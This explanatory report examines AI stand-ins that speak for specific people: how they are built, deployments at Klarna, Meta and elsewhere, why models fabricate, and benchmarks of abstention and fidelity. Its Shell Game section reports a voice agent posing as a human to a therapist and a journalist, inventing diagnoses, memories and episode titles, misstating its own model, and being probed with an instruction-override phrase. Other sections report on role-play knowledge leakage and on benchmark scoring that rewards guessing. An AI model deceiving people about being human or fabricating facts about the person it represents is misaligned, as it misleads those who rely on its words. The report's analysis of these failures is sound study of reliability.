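# Reliability of AI agents that speak for a specific person

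## What an AI stand-in is and how it is built

An AI stand-in is an AI system that speaks or acts for one identifiable living person, with that person's consent. Companies that sell these systems call them replicas, clones or digital twins. Chief executives have used them to present quarterly results and take calls from customers, and consultants refer people who can't afford their fees to a stand-in. In this report, "the represented person" means the person the system speaks for, and "the other party" means whoever is talking to it.

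Calling an AI stand-in a "clone" overstates what the technology can do. Most stand-ins run on a general language model (the base model), the kind of software behind ChatGPT or Claude, combined with a person's documents, some instructions and often a copy of the person's voice. They have the base model's weaknesses, above all fabrication (commonly called hallucination), which means presenting a statement as fact when it has no basis in the person's documents or in the world.

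### Consent, and one living person

Several related technologies use the same parts as an AI stand-in, and the closest is the deepfake made for fraud. In 2024 scammers imitated the voice of Mark Read, then chief executive of the advertising group WPP, and tried to persuade the head of one of its agencies to set up a new business, hoping to obtain money and personal information. The business magazine Raconteur, which describes the case, adds that employees who get used to hearing AI versions of their boss may fall for such calls more easily. The scammers may have used the same kind of software as a legitimate vendor, but Read had not agreed to be imitated.

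A customer-service bot speaks for a company, while an AI stand-in speaks for a specific person. Klarna, the Swedish payments firm, has run both. Its ordinary chatbot did the work of 700 full-time staff, according to company figures reported by Fortune (2024), and a customer who got a wrong answer from it had a complaint against Klarna. In 2025 Klarna opened a telephone line with an AI version of its chief executive, where a wrong answer also attributed to him something he had not said.

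Simulated survey respondents are a research tool. A researcher asks a model to answer as a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio might, or as a particular interviewee did, and studies the answers in bulk. Nobody treats them as statements from the real person. Bots of dead people do speak for an identifiable person, but that person can no longer read a transcript, correct it or switch the bot off. Even someone who agreed to such a bot before dying could not have agreed to what it would later say.

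Uber's "Dara AI" is a borderline case. Some of the company's teams built it as a version of chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi, who told a podcast that he learned of it from a team member, according to Fast Company's *Meet DaraAI* (2026). Staff present their slides to the bot before they present them to him. Entrepreneur's *Have a Complaint?* reports that they use it to find out what he would question and which ideas he would favour. It is unclear how the teams trained it. Khosrowshahi seemed pleased with the results, which is a kind of consent after the fact. Everyone involved treats the bot as a rehearsal partner, so its feedback on a slide does not commit him to anything.

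### One question through the system

In an invented example, an employee phones the stand-in for Maria Keller, who runs a mid-sized company, and asks, "Are we still opening the Lisbon office in the spring?"

Speech-to-text software first transcribes the audio. Names and figures are the most prone to error, and a misheard "Lisbon" is passed to later stages with nothing to mark it as doubtful. A plain transcript also omits the employee's tone, so a worried question and an idle one look the same.

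Before any conversation starts, the base model receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the employee never sees. Keller's instructions might be to answer as Maria Keller in the first person, keep replies short, rely on the passages supplied, and avoid discussing pay or competitors.

The next step is retrieval, a search of the personal record (the documents, recordings and answers the stand-in is meant to draw from). Retrieval is needed because these records can be large. The Star's *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to the AI me* reports that Adam Dorrell, who runs the software company CustomerGauge, gave his stand-in about two million words. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Three English words usually make about four tokens, so Dorrell's record comes to about 2.7 million tokens, which is more than most base models can take in at once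 and far too much to reread during a phone call.

So the software cuts the record into passages beforehand, perhaps a few hundred words each, and converts every passage into a vector: a long list of numbers, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The employee's question gets a vector too. The software scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

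cos θ = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

where q stands for the question and d for the passage, and places the handful with the highest scores in front of the model. This score measures closeness of topic and nothing else. If Keller approved the Lisbon office in a March memo and cancelled it in a June email, both passages will score well, and should only the memo make the cut, the model receives a stale fact that looks fresh.

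The base model now has one long text before it: the system prompt, the retrieved passages, the conversation so far and the question. It produces the reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary,

P(next token | instructions, passages, conversation, reply so far),

and the software picks one, usually from among the likeliest. Keller's record enters that expression only as some of the text to the right of the bar. What a chief executive is likely to say about a new office, in general, comes from the model's training on text by millions of other people. If the search turns up nothing about Lisbon, the calculation goes through all the same and a fluent sentence comes out, unless the instructions or the model's training push it towards abstention, which means saying that the answer is not known or passing the question to Keller herself.

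Text-to-speech software reads the reply aloud in a voice modelled on recordings of Keller, and on a video call another program animates a likeness of her face in time with the speech. Every stage adds delay, so some newer systems use a single model that takes in audio and produces audio.

Builders can also fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on the person's own writing to change its weights (the model's internal numbers). Fine-tuning is good at capturing how someone writes. A model tuned on ten years of Keller's emails will pick up her sentence length, her favorite words and the way she turns people down. Fine-tuning is a poor way to store facts, because a decision that appears in one memo barely changes the weights and nobody can trace a reply back to the memo it came from. When the decision changes, somebody has to train the model again, whereas with retrieval they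 only need to add a new file. A builder who wants both can fine-tune for style and use retrieval for content.

Press accounts rarely make clear whether a company changed a model's weights or only gave it documents and instructions, because "trained on" can mean either. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, used Claude to build a stand-in "trained" on podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. He calls it the "Jeremy Allaire skill". Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses "skill" to mean a folder of instructions and reference files that the model loads when a task calls for them, so Allaire probably supplied documents and instructions without changing the model's weights.

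### The voice is a separate purchase

A stand-in's voice and face do not affect what it says. Separate programs produce the likeness and the words, and they often come from different companies. HeyGen and Synthesia make video likenesses that recite whatever text a customer types. At the storage company Wasabi, a digital-content manager used such a tool to show the firm's staid head of sales on a horse in a cowboy costume for an internal meeting, and a marketing executive later addressed the Tokyo sales team in Japanese through her avatar. Steve Rafferty, a regional head at Zoom, used the same approach to open a quarterly meeting in fluent French, though Raconteur noted that the tool could not yet answer questions. By contrast, Allaire's skill, which began as a writing assistant, only composes sentences he might have written.

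Listeners nonetheless tend to judge the whole stand-in by its voice. A convincing likeness is now cheap to produce, and it is not evidence that the answers are good. *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (The Irish Times, 2026) attributes Meta's difficulties with photorealistic characters to the computing power needed for realism without lag. Those difficulties also concern only appearance, so Meta could solve them all and the character could still get company strategy wrong.

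### Reading, conversing, acting

The more a person delegates to an AI stand-in, the more can go wrong. With little delegated, the stand-in only reads a script. On 24 April 2026, analysts and investors on the quarterly call of Customers Bancorp, a Pennsylvania bank with $25.9 billion in assets, listened for nearly half an hour to what they took to be its chief executive, Sam Sidhu. He then told them that his opening remarks had been "delivered by my AI clone, not read by me". NDTV's *Not Read By Me* describes the clone as an AI-generated voice delivering a scripted section. One analyst said she was still recovering from the shock, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. bank CEO lets AI clone take over investor call, surprising analysts* (2026).

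Sidhu called it "a first in the history of public-company earnings calls", which is doubtful because Eric Yuan of Zoom, also a listed company, had an avatar deliver the opening comments of a results webinar in May 2025. Burleigh (2026) explains in *CEO of a $25.9 billion bank had his AI clone lead* that Sidhu wanted publicity for the bank's AI programme, including a multi-year contract with OpenAI.

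The call shows how good cloned voices have become, at least with listeners who have no reason for suspicion. It is a very weak test of reliability, because the system did not choose its own words. The questions afterwards were riskier, because investors hold a chief executive to his answers. Analysts pressed for details on deposit growth and a bad apartment-development loan, and one invited either Sidhu or his AI version to say what AI would do for revenue. Sidhu himself answered, saying he hoped to show results by the end of the year, "definitely into 2027".

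On 12 June 2025, Klarna opened a hotline in the United States and Sweden on which anyone could talk to an AI version of its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski. His AI clone had already presented company results in December 2024 and May 2025. A large language model generated the hotline's replies in real time, according to FinTech Weekly's *Klarna’s AI CEO Hotline Turns Feedback Into Dialogue*. Klarna sent a transcript and summary of each call to its product and engineering teams, and said it aimed to resolve any issues by the following day.

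The best account of the hotline in use is Shibu (2025), *I Called Klarna's New AI Hotline to Talk to the Company's 'CEO'*, by a reporter at the business magazine Entrepreneur. She found the voice uncannily close to the real one, but some of the replies sounded rehearsed, as though it were reading from documentation. When she asked what it takes to become chief executive of Klarna, it talked about "empowering people, being transparent" and putting the customer first. Siemiatkowski might well say that, but so might any other chief executive, and the answer doesn't visibly draw on his record. When she asked about self-driving cars, it politely returned to the subject of feedback, and when she asked about Affirm, a competitor, it said "I don't discuss other companies and their offerings". Those refusals look like a topic restriction, a limit on the subjects that a stand-in will discuss, probably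 written into the system prompt. One launch-day call on a model of mid-2025 cannot establish how often the hotline erred, but it does show a builder accepting bland answers for the sake of safety.

A stand-in that acts has tools to send an email, change a calendar or place an order. Most executives have not let their stand-ins do this. Dan Thompson, who runs the replica company Sensay, has his replica draft replies to his morning email, then reads each one and chooses whether to send it. Yuan has said he wants a digital twin that can make decisions on his behalf, and Rafferty says the next challenge is trusting a twin to make them.

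Muse, Meta's personal AI agent for consumers, can send emails, shop and book travel for its user, and it can phone American businesses to book a haircut or collect quotes. It is a borderline case of a stand-in because it acts in the user's name without pretending to be the user. The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse* reported in September 2026 that human contractors had quietly been making some of the calls. Meta used them because, according to an internal post, the success rate could reach 95 to 98 per cent with human callers and was lower with AI, though the post gave no figure for AI. One employee who had asked Muse to negotiate his cable bill found in the transcript that the contractor had made a racist reference. Meta suspended the contractor test. The remark would have been just as awkward for the employee if the AI had made it, because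 the cable company heard it from a caller acting for him.

When a stand-in has tools, it becomes more important to settle what it is allowed to promise, decide or do for the person it represents. Keller can correct a wrong sentence about Lisbon the next morning, but if the stand-in has emailed the landlord to accept the lease, she may be legally bound by that email.

### Present use

Most current experiments involve conversation. Circle's skill was open to all of the company's more than 1,000 employees in June 2026, and Allaire described it as something people can consult before they bring a matter to him. Meta's Zuckerberg character was at an early stage in April 2026, and Zuckerberg was helping to train and test it on his mannerisms, public statements and recent thinking about strategy. It is separate from his "CEO agent", which is meant to help him find information quickly. Meta appears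 not to have announced a launch or cancellation of the character since then.

People without an engineering staff can buy a ready-made stand-in. Delphi, which raised $16 million in 2025, turns a customer's content and instructions into a text and voice chatbot. Tavus sells video likenesses that can hold a live conversation. The podcaster Lenny Rachitsky has a Delphi bot that holds about 100 conversations a day, and he sends people to it who would otherwise have asked him for advice. He has since become an adviser to Delphi. When a reporter asked the bot about a hypothetical peanut brittle business for children, it answered that the real customers were the parents. The advice was sensible, but a general chatbot with no knowledge of Rachitsky could have given it.

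Others have found that few people want to use their stand-ins. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, tried offering his AI double for student meetings. "They actually want to meet me," he told The New York Times, in an article that The Star reprinted. Dorrell was delighted with his two-million-word version and expected it to handle enquiries from prospective customers, but it did not catch on. Neither man complained of wrong answers. Their students and customers wanted to deal with the person himself, and a better base model will not change that.

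### Three questions about any answer

A stand-in's statements can be judged by whether they are true, how closely they match what the represented person would say (fidelity), and whether the stand-in was entitled to make them (authority).

A stand-in can say what the person has authorised without saying what the person would say, or what is true. Before the chief executive's hotline, Klarna's marketing chief, David Sandström, set up his own during a round of budget cuts so that angry staff could complain to a voice like his. He designed it to apologise quickly and accept responsibility, so its apologies had his permission. It is much less certain that he would have apologised himself, call after call, given the reason he later offered an audience, in remarks quoted by Entrepreneur: "I just didn't want to hear the whining in the meetings anymore." If a caller had asked whether her team's money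 would come back next year, the reply could have been wrong even if Sandström had authorised it and would have said the same thing.

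## Why a stand-in invents facts about the person

Suppose Maria Keller's personal record contains the June email in which she cancelled the Lisbon office. If her stand-in tells an employee that the office opens in April, it contradicts the record. If the employee asks whom she consulted before cancelling, and the stand-in names her finance director although no document mentions anyone she consulted, it fills a gap in the record. If it adds that Portugal has left the euro, it makes an error about the wider world that is unrelated to her record.

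Better models help with some of these errors more than with others. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked several models how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, to illustrate answers that contradict the prompt. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models went as high as 7. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Similarly careful reading can stop a stand-in from contradicting Keller's email, but it can't recover the name of someone Keller consulted if nobody wrote the name down. The stand-in can then only abstain or guess, and an employee with no document to check will rarely notice a wrong guess.

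### Training to produce likely text

A language model starts out in pretraining, where it learns to predict an enormous body of text. The training adjusts the model so as to minimise

L = average of −log p(x),

where x is a piece of text from the training data and p(x) is the probability that the model gives it. The loss L falls as the model gives more probability to the kinds of sentence that people write. People often write that a chief executive consulted her finance director, so that sentence gets a fair amount of probability whether or not it is true of Keller.

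Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, prove that this objective leads to errors even when every sentence in the training data is true. Their argument uses the model as a classifier. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training data and half of them plausible errors picked at random. Count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of all plausible errors. If this test often misjudges statements, the model must also generate errors:

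error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

V is the set of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are at that threshold. Both corrections are usually small. For example, a person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so V is much smaller than E. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would lower its loss if δ were large.

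The misjudgement rate is high for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn the rules of spelling, but it can't work out a person's birthday from her name or job. For arbitrary facts, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once estimates how much the training data missed altogether, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. For someone like Keller, the training data lacks nearly everything an employee might ask about her week.

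In May 2025 the same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the group, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title for his doctoral dissertation, and none had the right title or year. These were only a handful of trials, but even though Kalai is a living person with a public career, the models filled the gaps in what they had learned about him with plausible details.

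The proof applies to a model that has only been pretrained and has well-calibrated probabilities, so it does not show that a finished product must fabricate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know." How close a stand-in comes to never hallucinating depends on what happens after pretraining.

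### Scoring that rewards a guess

Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce fabrication, and compare it with competing models on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while abstaining scores zero, so a model maximizes its score by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank an "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a fabrication.

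They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating the value of t in the instructions. A guess then pays only if

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t.

With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering makes sense only above 90 per cent confidence. A stand-in probably needs a similar threshold, because an employee who hears "I'll check with Maria" loses a few hours, while one who hears an invented answer may act on it. A company that judges its stand-in by the share of calls it handles without referring anything to Keller would be rewarding guesses, as the benchmarks mistakenly do.

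The arithmetic is sound, but any claim about how much benchmark scoring has shaped the models on sale is an inference, because the work includes no experiment comparing otherwise identical models trained under different scoring rules. Vempala, who co-wrote the research, called it "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Developers also have other ways to train against fabrication. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which presented the argument to the public, reported that GPT-5 had significantly fewer hallucinations but still produced some.

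### A familiar name

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces part of what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, when it declines to answer. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of "features", components that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features led to a given answer. They then strengthened or suppressed those features in the real model to see whether the answer changed.

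When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure. This reply came from a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in any exchange between a user and the assistant. Haiku answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan because features for well-known people and topics suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known" features for Batkin, Haiku named a sport seemingly at random, in some cases chess.

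The same error can happen without any interference. Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, with a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less prominent researcher who is one of Lindsey's co-authors. Some of the "known" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer about him too. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls this a misfire, in which the model recognises the name, the default "don't know" switches off, and the model gives a plausible guess instead.

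The interventions are good evidence that this mechanism exists in Haiku, but they have limits. Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they had to activate the features much more strongly than happens naturally. Switching on the "unknown name" features also failed to make Haiku decline the Jordan question. Ferrando and colleagues found corresponding features in Google's Gemma 2 2B, according to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, so the mechanism isn't unique to one company's models. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

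Applying this result to stand-ins is a guess, because the Haiku experiments used short questions with no documents attached. A stand-in for Mark Zuckerberg is much like the Karpathy example, since his name appears many times in the model's training data but what he said in yesterday's meeting does not. Keller's name is unfamiliar to the model at first, but her stand-in's prompt repeats it and surrounds it with details of her career. That could make her familiar enough to switch off the default, even though the prompt omits most of her life.

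### Playing someone who ought to know

A general assistant can say it doesn't know what Keller's doctor told her, but Keller would know. In the text models learn from, people asked about their own birthdays or illnesses mostly give an answer. A model whose system prompt says "You are Maria Keller" is therefore likely to give one too, even when it doesn't have the facts. This follows from how pretraining works, but no one has measured how strong the effect is in a modern stand-in.

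Some indirect evidence supports this. The "can't answer" features in Haiku respond to the format of a conversation between a user and an assistant, and the model learned to decline as part of the assistant role. When Haiku was given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without that format, it continued with "pickleball". Most stand-ins still use the assistant format, so playing a person may weaken the habit of declining without removing it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B often takes on a human persona as soon as a prompt gives it a role, more readily than the other models in the study. In one case, it said it was both a large language model and an engineer when asked whether it was a large language model.

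*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models respect the limits of a character's knowledge. In one scene, a game character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. The model playing the character receives the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the character speaks. A companion then asks what the mechanics said. Each of the 480 scenes had a second version with a different object and place, which allowed Zhang to subtract lucky guesses. Eleven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) revealed information the character couldn't know 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and 72 points more often when the speech was in English but out of earshot.

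In a separate call, ten of the eleven models recognised in at least 87 per cent of scenes that the character did not understand the foreign speech. The leak was just as large in the scenes they read correctly. One character said it couldn't understand a word and then mentioned the parking lot. These characters repeated real facts they shouldn't have had, so the experiment did not measure invention. It does show that a model can describe a limit correctly and then fail to keep to it, which is a problem for a builder whose main safeguard is an instruction to use only Keller's documents.

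Commercial models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 leaked at most 1 point above guessing, and Claude Opus 5.5 at most 5.4. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked 26 points when it had only the list of languages, and 3 points when Zhang allowed it more reasoning. But prompt details that should have been irrelevant sometimes affected the results. In the scenes with inaudible speech, changing the system prompt, character description, data layout and question raised leakage from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 for Sonnet. A builder who tidies up a stand-in's description of Keller could therefore weaken its limits without changing the rule that states them.

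The leak stopped when the model received only what its character could observe. A stand-in's builder can also keep documents out of the prompt, but the model can still use its general knowledge to make up a plausible illness or colleague.

*FURINA* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured fabrication in role-play more directly, with 20 characters and 7,181 test replies. Models that reason before answering played their parts better but fabricated more. Larger models did not reliably fabricate less. Every model did better with established characters than with ones created for the test, and Keller, who was not in any model's training data, is closer to the latter. GPT-4.1 scored the replies, and its scores correlated only moderately with human ones (about 0.63 on average), so small differences between models mean little. The finding on reasoning comes from models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1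 and may not hold for current ones. In Zhang's scenes, extra reasoning made Sonnet 5.5 more reliable at avoiding an error other than fabrication.

### Shell Game

The fullest account of a stand-in inventing facts about its subject comes from the journalist Evan Ratliff. In 2024 he cloned his voice, connected the clone to a chatbot and a phone line, and used it to make his calls for a podcast. Radiolab's *Shell Game* (2024) includes long excerpts from the calls.

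At first Ratliff gave the agent almost no information. He told it to make up a customer-service problem suited to whichever company it was calling, and it complained of slow internet. When asked for an account number, it gave 123456789, and when the call centre couldn't find that, it gave 987654321. In a sense it was following instructions, because Ratliff had asked for a made-up problem and hadn't supplied an account number.

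The therapy call is a better test, since by then Ratliff had written the agent a biography of himself as long as a magazine feature. He booked sessions at about $90 each with a human therapist, whom he calls Rebecca, without telling her she would be talking to software. When she asked about earlier diagnoses, the agent said that a professional had diagnosed mild depression and anxiety and had also mentioned a tendency towards perfectionism, a word that appeared nowhere in the biography. Ratliff conceded that the description more or less fitted him, but no therapist had ever said it.

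Rebecca then asked where the perfectionism came from, and the agent described a childhood full of pressure to excel. Every later reply built on the invented diagnosis. Ratliff noticed that Rebecca's skill made matters worse, because her attentive questions drew the agent beyond its biography and into problems he didn't think he had. The agent also agreed to put up affirmations around the house. Ratliff came to the next session in person to explain and apologise. Rebecca had noticed the odd delivery and wondered whether she was dealing with an anxious client who typed his answers for a bot to read.

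Other calls went well. Ratliff wanted to know whether American rules on robocalls applied to his project, so the agent rang his old friend Chris Giovinazzo, a partner at an Atlanta law firm. After some small talk, it raised the legal question and read out a definition of robocalls. Giovinazzo said that Ratliff was probably in the clear but should be careful, because ignorance of the law was no defence. The agent also correctly said that the two men had known each other since junior high, which was in the biography. Ratliff, who was reading a book over lunch during the call, thought the discussion was as good as one he would have had himself.

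Even in that call, the agent invented a memory. Giovinazzo joked that Ratliff had sabotaged his chances of making the basketball team in a game against someone called Hoyt. "Oh man, I remember that," the agent replied, and added that Hoyt had been a beast. Ratliff remembers only that both boys discovered at the tryouts that they were bad at basketball. An assistant could have said it had no record of the game, but the agent was playing an old friend, who would be expected to remember it.

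Ratliff had the agent interview Nikhil Gupta, chief executive of Vapi, whose software ran the agent. He wrote it the same notes he would have made for himself, a mix of questions and points to cover. Gupta realised at once that he was talking to an AI and played along. Over 15 minutes the agent covered most of the ground Ratliff would have covered, although it missed chances for follow-up questions. Ratliff found that it kept close to anything resembling a script, but this probably explains only part of its success. On both successful calls the agent mostly asked the questions, so the other party had to supply the facts and the agent had far fewer gaps to fill.

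When Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, called to interview Ratliff about the podcast, the agent claimed to be the real Ratliff. It had a short prompt and rough episode summaries. Albergotti told it to disregard its previous instructions and asked which model it ran on. It said GPT-3, but Albergotti (2024) later established in *Journalist Evan Ratliff's new podcast spotlights the deceptive power of AI voice clones* that it was running on GPT-4o. He then asked for the episode titles. The agent gave the correct number, six, but made up every title, including "AI Family Ties" and "A Therapist's Tale". The titles sound convincing because the agent knew from the summaries roughly what the episodes were about.

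Ratliff told Radiolab that he lost close to 90 per cent of the time he might have saved. He spent part of it correcting the agent's mistakes. He spent much of the rest apologising to the people it had called and asking for permission to use the recordings. Neither would have been necessary with an openly declared stand-in.

These calls don't provide an error rate for any model, let alone a current one. They are one man's calls, which he chose for a podcast, and GPT-4o is more than two years old. Ratliff later started a company staffed by AI agents with their own names and jobs. UX Magazine's *The Confabulation Machine* describes the agents' memory as "usually unreliable".

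### Would a smaller record help?

Ratliff's experience suggests that confining a stand-in to a small set of personal documents doesn't leave it with less to get wrong. His agent had a short biography that its subject had written, and the agent invented things as soon as a question went beyond it. Limiting the documents doesn't remove anything the base model learned about how therapists, executives and old friends talk.

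A simple formula helps to separate the effects. Let u be the share of questions that the record cannot answer, a the share of those on which the stand-in abstains, g the chance that a guess is right, and e the error rate on questions that the record can answer. Then

share of wrong answers = u(1 − a)(1 − g) + (1 − u)e.

Suppose u = 0.30, a = 0.60, g = 0.25 and e = 0.03. The unanswerable questions contribute 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.75 = 9.0 per cent and the answerable ones 0.70 × 0.03 = 2.1 per cent, for a total of 11.1 per cent. If the answers were independent, a caller who asked ten questions would have about a 69 per cent chance of hearing at least one wrong answer, but one invention can lead to several more, as happened with Rebecca's questions.

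A smaller record can reduce some errors. If Keller deletes the March memo that approved the Lisbon office, the search can no longer return it in place of the June email, so e falls. With these values, though, reducing e to zero would lower the total share of wrong answers only from 11.1 to 9.0 per cent. Deleting documents also removes answers, which raises u. If u rises above 0.37, the stand-in gives more wrong answers than it did before the clean-up, even if it makes no errors on the questions it can still answer.

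Adding the right documents works better. If they halve u to 0.15, the wrong share falls to about 7.1 per cent. Raising abstention from 0.60 to 0.90 with the original record reduces it to about 4.4 per cent. Doing both reduces it to about 3.7 per cent. Most of the remaining errors then come from questions that the record does answer, so removing stale memos matters more.

The formula doesn't account for the answerable questions that a stand-in will probably also turn away when it is pushed to abstain more often. A stand-in that refers everything to Keller is never wrong, but it is useless. The value of u also depends on the conversation as well as the record. The same biography left Ratliff's agent with few gaps when it was asking a lawyer for advice and many when a therapist was asking about his childhood.

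### What current models do when they lack the answer

The abstention rate depends heavily on the base model, and benchmarks now measure something close to it. *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, began with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A correct answer raises the score, a wrong one lowers it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged, which corresponds to t = 0.5 in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues. When Artificial Analysis announced the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 13 points on a scale from −100 to 100, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

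A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon has the best score, 54, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version that leaves out the questions that had become too easy. Claude Opus 5.5 follows with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The benchmark also measures a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate at 4 per cent, followed by Carbon at 11 per cent and Command A+ at 14 per cent.

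Models with similar scores can behave very differently when they lack the answer. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 per cent. Its net score is 46, so it must have answered about 22 per cent of all questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 10 per cent, which makes its hallucination rate nearly 70 per cent. The published figures for Carbon imply about 59 per cent correct, 5 per cent wrong and 37 per cent declined or partly answered. Carbon answers fewer questions correctly but is much more likely to decline when it lacks the answer.

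Carbon's behaviour looks preferable for a stand-in, because a stand-in's most important facts are in no model's training data. If these hallucination rates carried over to gaps in a personal record, and the other illustrative values stayed the same, about 5 per cent of answers would be wrong with Carbon and about 23 per cent with Fable. But a low hallucination rate isn't enough by itself. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the benchmark's first version, at 1 per cent, presumably because it declined nearly every question it couldn't answer, which would be most of the test for a model of that size.

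It is unknown whether the rates carry over. The benchmark's questions come from academic and industry sources, so each has a published answer that some model might have learned, and none concerns what a private person did recently. The benchmark tests knowledge stored in the model, without a personal record to search, and doesn't ask the model to answer as someone who would be expected to know. A model might abstain more readily when asked about a wholly unfamiliar name than about an obscure point of tax law, as happened with Michael Batkin. But a first-person role and a sympathetic listener might make it harder to abstain, as they seem to have done for Ratliff's agent.

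## Whether its answers are the ones the person would give

Suppose Maria Keller believes that new staff learn by sitting next to someone, and she tolerates home working only because two of her best engineers would otherwise leave. An employee asks her AI stand-in what she thinks of working from home, and it replies, "I'm all for it. I trust people to manage their own time." The stand-in has attributed to her a view she never held, even though a fact-checker would find nothing to correct and plenty of chief executives would give the same answer.

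Fidelity is how closely a stand-in's answers match those the person it represents would give, and it can conflict with accuracy. If Keller wrongly believes that a competitor is about to go bankrupt, a faithful stand-in repeats her mistake, while a stand-in that corrects the mistake is more accurate but less faithful.

### Style, opinion and judgment

A stand-in can copy how Keller writes without knowing what she thinks. TwinVoice, a benchmark cited in *Work Agents* by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), evaluates fidelity to a person's communication and persona. Keller's opinions are harder to reproduce, because the stand-in has to find them in the record or guess. Her judgment in a new case is harder still. If a supplier offered a discount this morning for a five-year commitment, nobody has written down how she would respond.

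Xu and colleagues point out that two analysts can draw different conclusions from the same records because they make different assumptions or accept different trade-offs. A stand-in that forecast sales better than the analyst it represented would be unfaithful to her, despite being more competent, because its answers would differ from hers.

In one test, researchers fine-tuned a model on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings, then put ten philosophical questions to both him and the model, collecting four unedited replies to each question from the model. Experts on his work and readers of a philosophy blog were largely able to tell which answers were his, according to *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026). The experiment dates from 2024 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about current models. It also doesn't separate style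 from opinion, since a judge might recognise the model by its phrasing even when it has his view right.

### The 85 per cent figure

The 85 per cent accuracy often cited in discussions of digital twins comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), a study of 1,052 American adults by Park, Zou and colleagues. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours, starting with their life story. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, filled in a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, then put each transcript in a model's prompt and had the model predict that person's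 answers.

The 85 per cent is a normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = (how often the model matches the person) / (how often the person repeats her own answers).

Suppose a model matches 68 per cent of someone's answers, and she repeats 80 per cent of them two weeks later. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an adjusted score of 0.85. This adjustment is reasonable in research, because a model can hardly predict an answer that changes with the person's mood. But someone who phones the model as her stand-in still gets 32 wrong answers in every 100.

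A model can have a normalised score of 100 per cent or more and still get some answers wrong. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question nine times out of ten, depending on the day. Two of her answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A model that always answers "yes" matches her 90 per cent of the time. Dividing by her own consistency gives it a score of 0.90 / 0.82, or about 110 per cent. In practice, the original simulations, which ran on GPT-4o, scored 105 per cent on a question about whether the participant's mother had worked.

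In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, using the same people and interviews. The table gives results for 150 survey questions. Its right-hand column divides each match rate by 79.5%, the rate at which participants gave the same answers when asked again.

| Basis for the answer | Matches the person | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
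| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

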